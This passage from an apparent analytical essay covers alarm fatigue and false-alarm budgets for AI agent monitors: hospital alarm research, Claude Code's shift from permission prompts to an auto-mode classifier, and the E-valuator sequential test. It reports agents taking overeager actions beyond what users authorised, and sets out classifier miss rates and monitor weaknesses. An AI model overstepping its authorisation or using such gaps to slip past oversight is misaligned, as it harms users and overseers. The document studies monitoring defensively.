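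Checking works only if the person recognises the real case, and people are bad at spotting rare things. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that used an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%.

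*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people can still tell them from non-targets about as well, but they require more evidence before reporting one, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. The smaller studies found larger effects, which may indicate publication bias, so the true effect could be weaker than the pooled estimate.

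A reviewer sees only what the monitor flags, so the prevalence that matters for their work is the monitor's precision. Suppose that when half the alarms are real, a reviewer misses 10% of the real ones and treats 10% of the false ones as real. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. If this reviewer's miss rate rises to 35% but their ability to tell real alarms from false ones doesn't change, a model with two normal curves implies that they treat only 1.5% of the false alarms as real.

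With two real alarms and 100 false ones a day, as in Axelsson's example, the reviewer would then pass on 1.3 real alarms and 1.5 false ones, instead of 1.8 real and 10 false. Whoever handles the cases next would have much less work, but the reviewer would miss more than a quarter of the attacks they would otherwise have caught.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe's group tried to remove it, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. According to Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every case during the rare-target search itself makes the shift larger, probably because people keep learning that "nothing there" was the right answer.

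### Ways of reducing alarms

Most alarms are brief, so a short delay before the monitor sounds can remove a large share of them. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). The other simple remedy is to widen the alarm limits, but both remedies can let real trouble go unnoticed for longer.

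In one randomised trial reviewed by Paine and colleagues, lowering the alarm limit for blood oxygen from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but patients had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen. The researchers calculated that delaying alarms by 15 seconds would have cut them about as much, though staff might have detected sudden, severe drops later. Paine and colleagues found seven other studies of ways to reduce alarms, but most changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change helped.

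A later trial had a better result. Warakomska, Bachman and Wilinska (2019), in *Evaluation of two SpO2 alarm strategies during automated FiO2 control*, switched 21 newborns every 24 hours between tight limits with a 30-second delay and limits about two percentage points wider with a 90-second delay. The looser settings cut the median number of oxygen alarms from 5.2 to 1.6 an hour, and the babies spent no more time at dangerous oxygen levels. But a machine was continuously adjusting these babies' oxygen, so the nurses were only a backup. The same settings might be less safe where a nurse has to make every adjustment.

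Adjusting limits to the patient makes sense when a few patients cause so many of the alarms. The patient with 211 alarms an hour needed only a higher heart-rate limit and a silent setting for the irregular rhythm. *The impact of wearable continuous vital sign monitoring on deterioration detection* describes a hospital team that reviewed its alarm data every few days and adjusted the limits with clinical managers, which cut alarms by 82%, from 11.41 per patient per day to 2.01. This took continuing work by people who understood both the data and the patients.

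Harm to patients is much harder to measure than the number of alarms. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) made patient harm their main outcome in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, a study of alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling leaves a bed or chair. Eighteen wards in Melbourne began with their usual use of these alarms, then switched at randomly chosen times to using few or none. Hospital representatives had agreed beforehand that up to two extra falls per 1,000 bed-days would be acceptable, given the money and staff time the alarms require and the sleep they disturb.

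Wards that reduced the alarms had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed-days, with an upper confidence limit just under 2. Wards told to eliminate them had an estimated 0.90 more, with an upper limit of 3.68, so a harmful increase remained possible. Many wards didn't fully follow their instructions, which makes the comparison less clear. Even with 157,037 bed-days of data, the researchers couldn't show that the alarms prevented falls or that removing them was safe.

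There is little evidence that cutting false alarms makes nurses respond faster, as it should if false alarms are what slows them down. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (2025) found that response times in two intensive care units did not improve after a programme to reduce alarm fatigue. But the comparison left out responses longer than 20 seconds, and the delays that Bonafide and colleagues measured lasted many minutes. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026), a review of more recent work, still found little direct evidence on whether fewer alarms help nurses watch their patients better, or whether the improvements last.

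### From nurses to reviewers of agent transcripts

People who review agent transcripts, and users who approve an agent's commands one at a time, very likely discount unreliable alarms too, since both nurses and students in a laboratory do. The hospital data suggest that this discounting may depend on the source of the alarm. If it does, one noisy detector need not ruin a reviewer's trust in the others, provided the reviewer can see which detector raised each alarm. As Axelsson warned, keeping the number of alarms manageable isn't enough if almost all of them are false.

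Rare harm is probably easy to miss in transcripts too. Older research on vigilance tested brief signals that vanish if nobody notices them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that radiologists and baggage screeners study images that stay in view until they choose to move on. A transcript also stays in view, so the baggage experiments are the closer comparison. But finding a knife in an X-ray is a different skill from judging whether a sequence of commands was authorised, and the size of the effect of rarity could differ a lot. Reviewers who seldom learn whether they were right may also shift their judgments less than laboratory subjects who get feedback after every case.

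The response times in minutes don't carry over to transcript review. A nurse has to leave another patient and walk to the room, and often has good reason to finish something first. A tired transcript reviewer might open every alarm promptly but only skim it, and response times wouldn't show that. A better test would insert transcripts that contain known harm and count how many the reviewer catches. This would measure the problem but might not fix it, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such test cases improved sensitivity no more than having two people screen each case.

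Delaying alarms, as hospitals do, would work for only some agent alarms. Delays work in hospitals because a low oxygen reading often corrects itself within seconds, but a deleted database won't restore itself during a 30-second delay. A delay would suit an alarm about an agent that seems stuck in a loop, since the agent may get out by itself and a few more wasted steps do little damage.

Separate limits for each source look more promising, because false alarms from agents probably cluster by project, much as those in hospitals cluster by patient. A team that does legitimate security testing could have its own threshold, like the patient with the fast heartbeat. But an attacker who discovers the looser threshold could route harmful work through that project, a risk that hospitals don't face when they set heart-rate limits.

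## Claude Code: from human approval prompts to a classifier with a limit per session

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. A permission prompt works like an alarm that sounds for nearly every command, so its per-step false-alarm rate is close to 100%, and the user alone has to judge which actions are safe. Alarm fatigue in hospitals suggests that users would do this poorly. Anthropic has since measured how poorly they do it, and has given most of these decisions to a classifier.

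### What users do with permission prompts

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. But people have many reasons to change a plan that are unrelated to danger, so the higher rejection rate shows only that they read some requests with care.

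By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so the user couldn't make an informed choice.

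*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the general direction of the work instead of each command, which a count of approved prompts would not show.

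### A planted dangerous command

To test whether users reject dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same commands.

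The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's head-to-head counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Keeping the human prompt in addition to the classifier would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and the classifier had made mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. They caught six, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people too.

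Testers also rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like fatigue, but it could also be the effect of rarity found in baggage screening, since each tester had seen dozens of harmless prompts and had good reason to expect another. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

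The study has other weaknesses. The testers were working on an artificial codebase and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer whose own database is at risk. But they also knew they were in a test, and one dangerous command in a session is probably far more than most developers meet. Both should have helped them catch the command. Because each person saw only one planted command, the study can't show whether catching one makes people more alert afterwards. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which sells better if it interrupts people less. A classifier built around Anthropic's idea of a dangerous command may do unusually well on dangerous commands that Anthropic chose.

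None of this seems likely to reverse a gap of 75 percentage points, since sampling error is only about two points either way. The 13.6% is less reliable as an estimate of what developers catch in their own work. When Anthropic first described the classifier in March 2026, it conceded that switching to it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. The August results suggest that few people check that carefully, though Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure by hand.

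A high recall means little without a false-alarm rate, and the study reports none for users or the classifier. In production, users reject 3% of prompts, and nearly all prompts are harmless, so their false-alarm rate can't be much above 3%. The classifier's measured rate is 0.4%. On these figures, the classifier catches more dangerous actions than users do and probably blocks fewer harmless ones. However, the figures come from different traffic, and users may reject a harmless command simply to steer the agent elsewhere.

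Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

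### The classifier that replaced the prompts

Anthropic released a preview of the new arrangement, called auto mode, on 24 March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August, it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written to allow or forbid particular actions, except those so broad that they would let almost any code run. It then allows file reads, searches and most edits inside the project folder. The classifier checks nearly everything else, mostly shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and sub-agent launches.

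The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and removed the results because they can contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic tried putting both back, the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent trying to be helpful goes beyond what the user authorised.

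The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no in a single token (roughly a word), with instructions to block when in doubt. If it answers yes, a second stage reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Calls that pass the first stage run immediately, so Claude Code pays for the slow reasoning on only a small share of them. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

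| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the 10,000 calls, the first stage wrongly flagged about 850. The second stage cleared about 810 of those, but adding it also led to more misses, as a stricter threshold would have. In the idealised model with two normal curves, a detector with the first stage's error rates would catch about 59% of overeager actions if its threshold were tightened until false alarms fell to 0.4%. The two stages together catch 83% at that false alarm rate, so the reasoning seems to help the classifier tell overeager actions from acceptable ones, as well as making it flag fewer calls.

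That comparison is rough because the sample has only 52 actions. A miss rate of 17% means about nine misses, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the user as having consented to it. Recognising dangerous commands more accurately wouldn't fix that error, just as better pattern-matching wouldn't remove the benign triggers that security analysts complain about.

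The base-rate problem applies here too. With 83% recall and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, about one checked call in 200 must be harmful for half of all blocks to be correct. If harmful calls are rarer than that, most blocks are false. A human reviewer might stop trusting the classifier after many false alarms, but here the blocks go back to the agent, which doesn't become slower to respond after repeated false blocks.

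The March error rates also describe an older classifier. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in July Anthropic made Sonnet 5 the default for customers' sessions. The company then worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the user's environment, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic published no new false-alarm rate with this result, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement, if any, came from blocking more actions overall.

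### How the cost of one false alarm sets the budget

When an action is blocked, Claude Code tells the model to look for a safer way and not to work around the boundary, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. Suppose each false alarm takes as much time as c steps, and the developer is willing to lose a fraction w of the agent's working time to false alarms. At a false alarm rate of p per step, the loss is pc, so p can be as high as w/c. If a false alarm leads to one retry, c is 1, and a developer who accepts a 1% loss can allow a false alarm rate of 1% per step, however long the run.

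Now suppose that each false alarm ends the run, and the agent has to start again. Let E(T) be the average number of steps needed to complete a run of T steps. The agent must first get through T − 1 steps and then take one more, and with probability p that last step raises a false alarm and sends it back to the beginning:

E(T) = E(T − 1) + 1 + p·E(T).

Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives

E(T) = ((1 − p)^(−T) − 1) / p.

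At 0.4%, completing a 100-step run takes 123 steps on average, which is tolerable, but completing a 1,000-step run takes about 13,500. The number could be higher in practice, because a new attempt at the same task would probably trigger the same false alarm. When false alarms are rare enough for most runs to succeed, each one occurs about halfway through on average, so c is about T/2. The permitted rate is then about 2w/T, which shrinks as runs get longer.

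Waiting for a person falls between these extremes. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, agents made about 150 calls an hour, so an hour's wait costs about 150 steps. With a permitted loss of 1%, the budgets come out as follows:

| Consequence of a false alarm | Steps lost per false alarm | Highest permitted per-step rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retries | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| The agent retries, and every twentieth false alarm also means an hour's wait for a person | About 8.5 | 1 in 850 |
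| Every false alarm means an hour's wait for a person | About 150 | 1 in 15,000 |
| A run of 1,000 steps starts again | About 500 | 1 in 50,000 |

Anthropic's measured false alarm rate of 1 in 250 meets only the first row's requirement. The same classifier would therefore be adequate in a tool that lets the agent retry but useless in one that stops at the first alarm.

A retry is only this easy if the agent can find another way to do the job. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents an approver that runs a command in an isolated copy of the environment, reports the effects and gives the reason for any block. The paper describes two cases in which the agent found another way. In one, the agent learned that a command would destroy data, so it backed up the database and ran only the part of the job that the user needed. In most Claude Code sessions, by contrast, the agent learns only the name of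 the rule it broke, according to Anthropic's documentation. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a different problem. If the user objects to the whole purpose of an action, an agent that looks for another way to achieve it can seem to be overreaching.

### Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session

Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, and the user gets a permission prompt again. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. According to Anthropic's documentation, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the total persists throughout the session and resets only after it reaches twenty and triggers a prompt. Users can't change either limit.

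The limit of twenty turns a budget of zero false alarms per run into a budget of nineteen. If false blocks are independent, their number in T checked calls follows, very nearly, a Poisson distribution with mean Tp. The chance of reaching twenty is one minus the chance of getting nineteen or fewer:

1 − Σ e^(−Tp)(Tp)^j / j!, summed over j from 0 to 19.

At a rate of 0.4%, the formula gives:

| Checked calls in the session | Expected false blocks | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least twenty |
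|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 63% | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% | About 1 in 100 million |
| 2,500 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 4,000 | 16 | Over 99.9% | 19% |
| 5,000 | 20 | Over 99.9% | 53% |
| 7,500 | 30 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

So the limit is very unlikely to take effect within about 2,500 checked calls and almost certain to take effect by 7,500. Few sessions today reach even 2,500. The 99th-percentile session in the logs of Zhu and colleagues had 1,438 calls, and many of those would have skipped the classifier. If the classifier checked every call, an agent making 1,129 calls a day, like the one that ran a small app company, would trigger one prompt every four or five days on average.

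Suppose a developer wants no more than 1% of harmless sessions to reach twenty blocks. Sessions can then average about 11 false blocks. Over 1,000 checked calls, this permits a false block rate of 1.1% per call, about 1,100 times the 1 in 100,000 needed if the limit were one block. The higher limit allows much longer sessions at a given false block rate, but the permitted rate still falls in proportion to session length. At 10,000 checked calls it is 0.11%, well below the rate Anthropic measured in March.

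The twenty blocks include correct ones as well as false alarms, so an agent that often oversteps will reach the limit sooner. Anthropic intends this, and describes the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. A higher limit would suit very long runs, but it would also give a misbehaving agent more attempts before a person checked.

If false blocks were independent, they would almost never reach the limit of three blocks in a row. With a false block rate of 0.4% per call, the chance that three given calls in a row are all falsely blocked would be 0.4% cubed, or about 1 in 16 million. In a session of 5,000 checked calls, the chance of at least one such run would be about 0.03%.

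Retries make consecutive blocks much more likely than this. After a block, the agent usually tries another way of doing the same thing, and the classifier judges the new attempt against nearly the same transcript. If it blocked an upload because nothing in the transcript showed that the storage belonged to the user's company, that evidence will still be missing on the second attempt. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests to restart services. Agents retried blocked commands individually, which inflated the number of false blocks.

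Let r be the chance that a retry after a false block is also falsely blocked. A streak of false blocks then reaches three with probability r². If 0.4% of all calls are still false blocks, a session of 1,000 checked calls contains about four of them, spread over 4(1 − r) streaks. About 3.5% of such sessions would have three false blocks in a row if r is 10%, 22% if r is 30%, and 39% if r is 50%. Anthropic hasn't published r, but if it is anywhere in this range, users will usually run into the limit of three in a row, in sessions far shorter than 5,000 calls.

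Clustering makes a session less likely to have any false blocks, but more likely to have twenty. With r at 50%, and ignoring the other limit, the chance of reaching twenty within 2,500 checked calls rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

It is still sensible to ask the user after three blocks in a row. A false alarm leads to just one retry only if that retry succeeds, and after three failures the next one seems likely to fail too. The user can often resolve the problem in seconds by supplying the fact the classifier lacked.

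### When there is nobody to ask

Developers also run Claude Code in a headless mode, where a script starts the agent and no user is present to answer prompts. In Anthropic's original design, Claude Code terminated the process when a headless run reached either limit. The twentieth false block therefore ended the run, and the agent lost any work it hadn't finished. A headless run of 5,000 checked calls had about an even chance of being terminated by false alarms alone, and three false blocks in a row could end it much earlier.

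Anthropic has since changed the rule. According to its current documentation, when a headless run reaches a limit, only the blocked action fails and the agent keeps working. A developer can also connect a separate tool to answer permission prompts as a fallback.

This is a clear improvement for false alarms, because each one now leads only to a retry, however many there are. But it also means that if an unattended agent keeps trying to do something harmful, no number of blocks will bring in a person or end the run. Safety then depends on the classifier catching every attempt, which is hard to rely on when it misses 17% of real overeager actions. A developer could keep some of the old protection by having a person review the run later whenever the number of blocks reached twenty. This would take reviewers' time but wouldn't interrupt the agent.

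### The rate depends on the traffic

All of these calculations assume the 0.4% figure, which Anthropic measured on its own employees' calls, most of which were presumably routine. Ji and colleagues instead wrote 128 non-routine prompts asking an agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. The prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things the action could affect, and whether it touched a low-risk or a high-risk part of the system. Every environment contained similar-looking items that the user had not authorised the agent to touch, such as a colleague's job with nearly the same name.

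The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. A fixed rule determined which targets each prompt authorised, and another Claude model used it to judge every action. A human who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44. The results were far worse than Anthropic's:

| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 115 of 142 (81.0%) |
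| The 160 actions that the classifier checked | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) |

The other 93 actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check, so every harmful edit among them counted as a miss and no harmless edit could count as a false alarm. The second row describes the classifier more fairly, while the first is closer to what a user would experience.

The test by Ji and colleagues shows that a single classifier can have a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on one kind of work and 32% on another. They acknowledge that it doesn't show Anthropic's figures were wrong. More than half of the actions in the test were harmful, and they made each harmful action resemble a harmless one as closely as they could. Claude Code's users don't usually make requests like these. The test also covered only one model, in April 2026, on four synthetic kinds of task, with each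 prompt run once.

The false alarm rate varied widely even within the test. Auto mode blocked 9.2% of harmless actions on requests about low-risk parts of the system and 34.8% on requests about high-risk parts. It missed 88.1% of harmful actions on the low-risk parts and 74.7% on the high-risk parts. Much of this looks like a change of operating point, with the classifier more likely to block any action when more is at stake. That policy is reasonable if mistakenly restarting a live service would be damaging, but it also means that the people who look after such services get most of the false alarms.

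Auto mode helped users only slightly, raising the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% without any permission checks to 32.8%. The gain came from restarting services, where safe completions rose from 43.8% to 59.4% even though auto mode blocked 13 of 40 harmless actions in that group. The agent did slightly worse with auto mode when clearing out stored files, partly because the classifier blocked some legitimate operations, and these false alarms sometimes did more harm than forcing a retry.

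At a false-alarm rate of 31.9%, a session would reach twenty false blocks after about 63 harmless checked calls, compared with 5,000 at Anthropic's rate of 0.4%. Even if only one checked call in a hundred resembled those in the test and the rest were routine, the average rate would rise to about 0.7%, and the expected number of false blocks would reach twenty after 2,800 calls.

An administrator can lower a company's false alarm rate by adding its repositories, storage and internal services to the classifier's trusted list. By default, auto mode trusts only the project folder and the remote repositories already connected to it, and treats everything else as external. Like setting a heart-rate alarm limit for one patient, extending the list takes local knowledge. The list also has to stay narrow, because the classifier is less likely to block actions that send data to a trusted destination.

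To learn their own false alarm rate, companies will need a more informative measure than the number of sessions with a block. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective without slowing legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone could just as well explain that figure. If the false alarm rate is 0.4% per call and errors are independent, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless checked calls would include a block.

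## E-valuator: one false-alarm limit for a whole trajectory

Claude Code can tolerate several false blocks in a session because most of them only lead to a retry. A monitor that ends a run at its first alarm needs a limit on the chance of any false alarm in the whole run, and the developer usually has to set that limit without knowing how long the run will be. Statisticians have studied this kind of problem since the 1940s. E-valuator (Sadhuka et al., first posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026) applies their methods to agents.

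### Why repeated checks inflate an ordinary test

An ordinary statistical test fixes the amount of data in advance. For example, a researcher collects 100 observations, computes a statistic once, and rejects the hypothesis that nothing unusual is happening if the statistic falls in the most extreme 5% of values expected under that hypothesis. The 5% false-alarm rate holds only for a single check. A researcher who checks after every observation and stops at the first extreme value has another chance of a false alarm with each check.

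For independent, normally distributed observations, the chance of a false rejection is about 14% after five looks, 19% after ten, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. It grows more slowly than the compounding formula predicts for independent checks, because successive looks share most of their data, but it still approaches 100% if the researcher never stops looking. Repeated checking is common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. A runtime monitor also has to check repeatedly, because it is meant to raise an alarm before the run ends.

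Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, allows a check after every observation. It compares two specific hypotheses, for example that a run is harmless and 10% of its steps look suspicious, or that it is harmful and 40% do. After each step, the test computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of everything seen so far if the run is harmful, divided by its probability if the run is harmless. The test ends with a verdict of harmful if the ratio rises to an upper boundary, or harmless if it falls to a lower one. Otherwise, it continues to the next step. For a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the boundaries are approximately (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). With α at 1% and β at 10%, they are about 90 and 0.1.

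The lower boundary lets a factory inspector accept a batch of goods and stop testing. Using it in an agent monitor is dangerous, because an agent that has behaved well for fifty steps can still do harm on the next one. A monitor therefore needs a test that can raise an alarm at any step but never declares a run safe before the run ends.

### Betting against a harmless run

Modern versions of such a test use an imaginary bettor who starts with 1 unit of money and bets at each step that the run is not harmless. The bettor can choose any bets that would be fair if the run were harmless and can put all the winnings into the next bet, but can never owe money. If the bettor gets rich, that is evidence that the run isn't harmless.

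With the percentages above, the best bet multiplies the bettor's money by 40/10 = 4 when a step looks suspicious and by 60/90 = 2/3 when it doesn't. In a harmless run, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair. Statisticians call the bettor's wealth a test martingale because it starts at 1, never becomes negative, and, in a harmless run, has an expected value after the next step that always equals its current value. This wealth equals Wald's likelihood ratio. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) notes that Wald's test depends on this martingale property, although Wald didn't present it that way.

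Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a bettor rarely gets rich. If M_t is the wealth after step t, Ville's inequality states that in a harmless run

P(M_t ≥ 1/α at any step t) ≤ α.

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example of a sequence of fair bets, in which the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half.

Suppose the bettor quits on reaching 1/α, and let q be the chance of ever getting there in a harmless run. No quitting rule can make a fair game profitable, so the bettor's average final wealth is at most 1. But the bettor finishes with at least 1/α with probability q, and with at least zero otherwise, so the average is at least q/α. Therefore q/α ≤ 1, which means q ≤ α. This argument doesn't depend on the number of steps, so the same threshold works for a run of any length.

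A developer who wants false alarms in at most 1% of harmless runs sets the threshold at 100. A run in which four of the first six steps look suspicious would go as follows:

| Step | Looks suspicious? | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | No | 2/3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Yes | 4 | 10.7 |
| 4 | Yes | 4 | 42.7 |
| 5 | No | 2/3 | 28.4 |
| 6 | Yes | 4 | 113.8 |

The monitor raises an alarm at step 6, which is unusually early. In a harmful run, the natural logarithm of the wealth rises by about 0.31 per step on average, so the wealth takes roughly 15 steps to reach 100 and roughly 22 to reach 1,000. Making the limit ten times stricter therefore delays the alarm by about seven steps, as long as the harmful behaviour continues. This is a much smaller drawback than that of tightening a threshold on single steps, which makes the monitor miss more harm altogether.

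However, no single step in this example can raise the alarm, because each step multiplies the bettor's wealth by at most 4. Detecting harm that consists of one deletion requires a monitor whose scores can provide much stronger evidence. A long harmless stretch also shrinks the bettor's wealth almost to nothing, which makes harm that starts late much harder to detect.

Real harmless runs don't all follow one known distribution. Ramdas and colleagues describe a bettor who handles this by playing a separate game against each distribution that counts as harmless and reporting the lowest wealth across the games. This lowest wealth is an e-process, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 no matter when the bettor stops or which of those distributions is true. Ville's inequality also holds for e-processes.

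### How E-valuator turns scores into evidence

E-valuator starts from a verifier, a model that scores the run after each step, often by estimating the chance that the agent will end with a correct answer. It treats the scores as data and asks whether the sequence so far looks more like the sequences from failed runs or those from successful ones. Its statistic is the density ratio

M_t = p₀(scores up to step t) / p₁(scores up to step t),

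where p₀ is the probability density for failed runs and p₁ the density for successful runs. If both densities were known, M_t would be the wealth of the bettor whose money grows fastest, on average and on a logarithmic scale, when the run is going to fail.

These densities are unknown, but a classifier can estimate their ratio using Bayes' rule. For each step, Sadhuka and colleagues train a logistic regression on past runs to estimate the chance of success from the scores so far. They convert this to the odds of failure, then divide by the odds of failure before any scores came in to get the density ratio. Suppose 60% of all runs succeed, and the classifier gives the current run a 10% chance of success. The odds of failure are now 9 to 1, the initial odds were 2 to 3, and the density ratio is 9 ÷ (2/3) = 13.5.

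Because the estimate can be wrong, a threshold of 1/α no longer guarantees the false-alarm limit. E-valuator instead computes M_t at every step of a separate set of successful runs and applies the method of maxima described earlier, setting the threshold above the highest value in nearly every run. The limit then holds because of this calibration data, whatever statistic is used. The betting theory only supplies a statistic that should catch failures quickly.

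E-valuator detects runs that will fail, which is different from detecting harmful conduct. An agent can complete its task by using a password without permission, or fail without hurting anyone. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest early detection of unsafe runs as a future application. That would require a verifier that scores harm, a set of runs known to be harmless, and enough harmful runs to train the classifier. Harmful runs are rare in ordinary use, so a developer would probably have to stage most of them.

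### How many successful runs the calibration needs

The most cautious threshold that calibration on n successful runs can justify is the highest of the n maxima. It is too low if more than a fraction α of all successful runs would exceed it, and this happens only if none of the n runs came from the top α of the distribution. Each run avoids the top α with probability 1 − α, so all n avoid it with probability (1 − α)^n. The developer wants this chance to be at most δ, which requires

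n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With fewer runs, E-valuator sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm. For δ = 5%, the requirements are:

| Limit on false alarms per run | Successful runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The rule of three applies here too, but to whole runs instead of steps. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on their length, but 299 runs of 1,000 steps contain about 300,000 steps, almost exactly the number of harmless steps needed to verify a per-step rate of 1 in 100,000. Calibrating on maxima therefore saves no data in this comparison, though it still allows for dependence between steps.

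With the 99 runs given earlier for a 1% limit, the false-alarm rate is at most 1% on average over all the calibration sets a developer might draw, but there is a 37% chance that a particular set produces a threshold that is too low. The 299 runs reduce that chance to 5%. Because of this remaining risk, the overall chance of a false alarm is bounded only by α + δ. To keep the total within 1%, Sadhuka and colleagues would divide it into 0.9% for α and 0.1% for δ, which raises the requirement to 765 calibration runs, in addition to the runs that train the classifiers.

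With the minimum of 299 runs, the monitor is also stricter than it needs to be, because on average only about one new successful run in 300 would exceed the highest of the 299 maxima. With 1,000 runs, the rule allows four maxima to exceed the threshold, so the threshold is lower and recall improves.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses the same formula to test monitors that read an agent's internal activity. One test, on agents using customer-management software, did not meet the requirement because it had only 23 independent groups of harmless runs for calibration, and even a 10% limit needs 29. The monitors therefore had no valid threshold and raised no alarms, and Gao rightly does not count their zero false alarms as a success.

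Labelling is also difficult when the target is harm. A maths problem has a known answer, but a reviewer may overlook harm in a transcript and label the run harmless. If one such run gets the highest score among the 299, it sets the threshold, and the monitor will miss any harmful run that scores lower.

### E-valuator's results

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of questions with three agents: Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasons step by step. They measured each verifier by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random successful run above a random failed one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. They also tried a slightly relaxed version of the 1/α threshold, whose guarantee holds only if the density ratio is exact.

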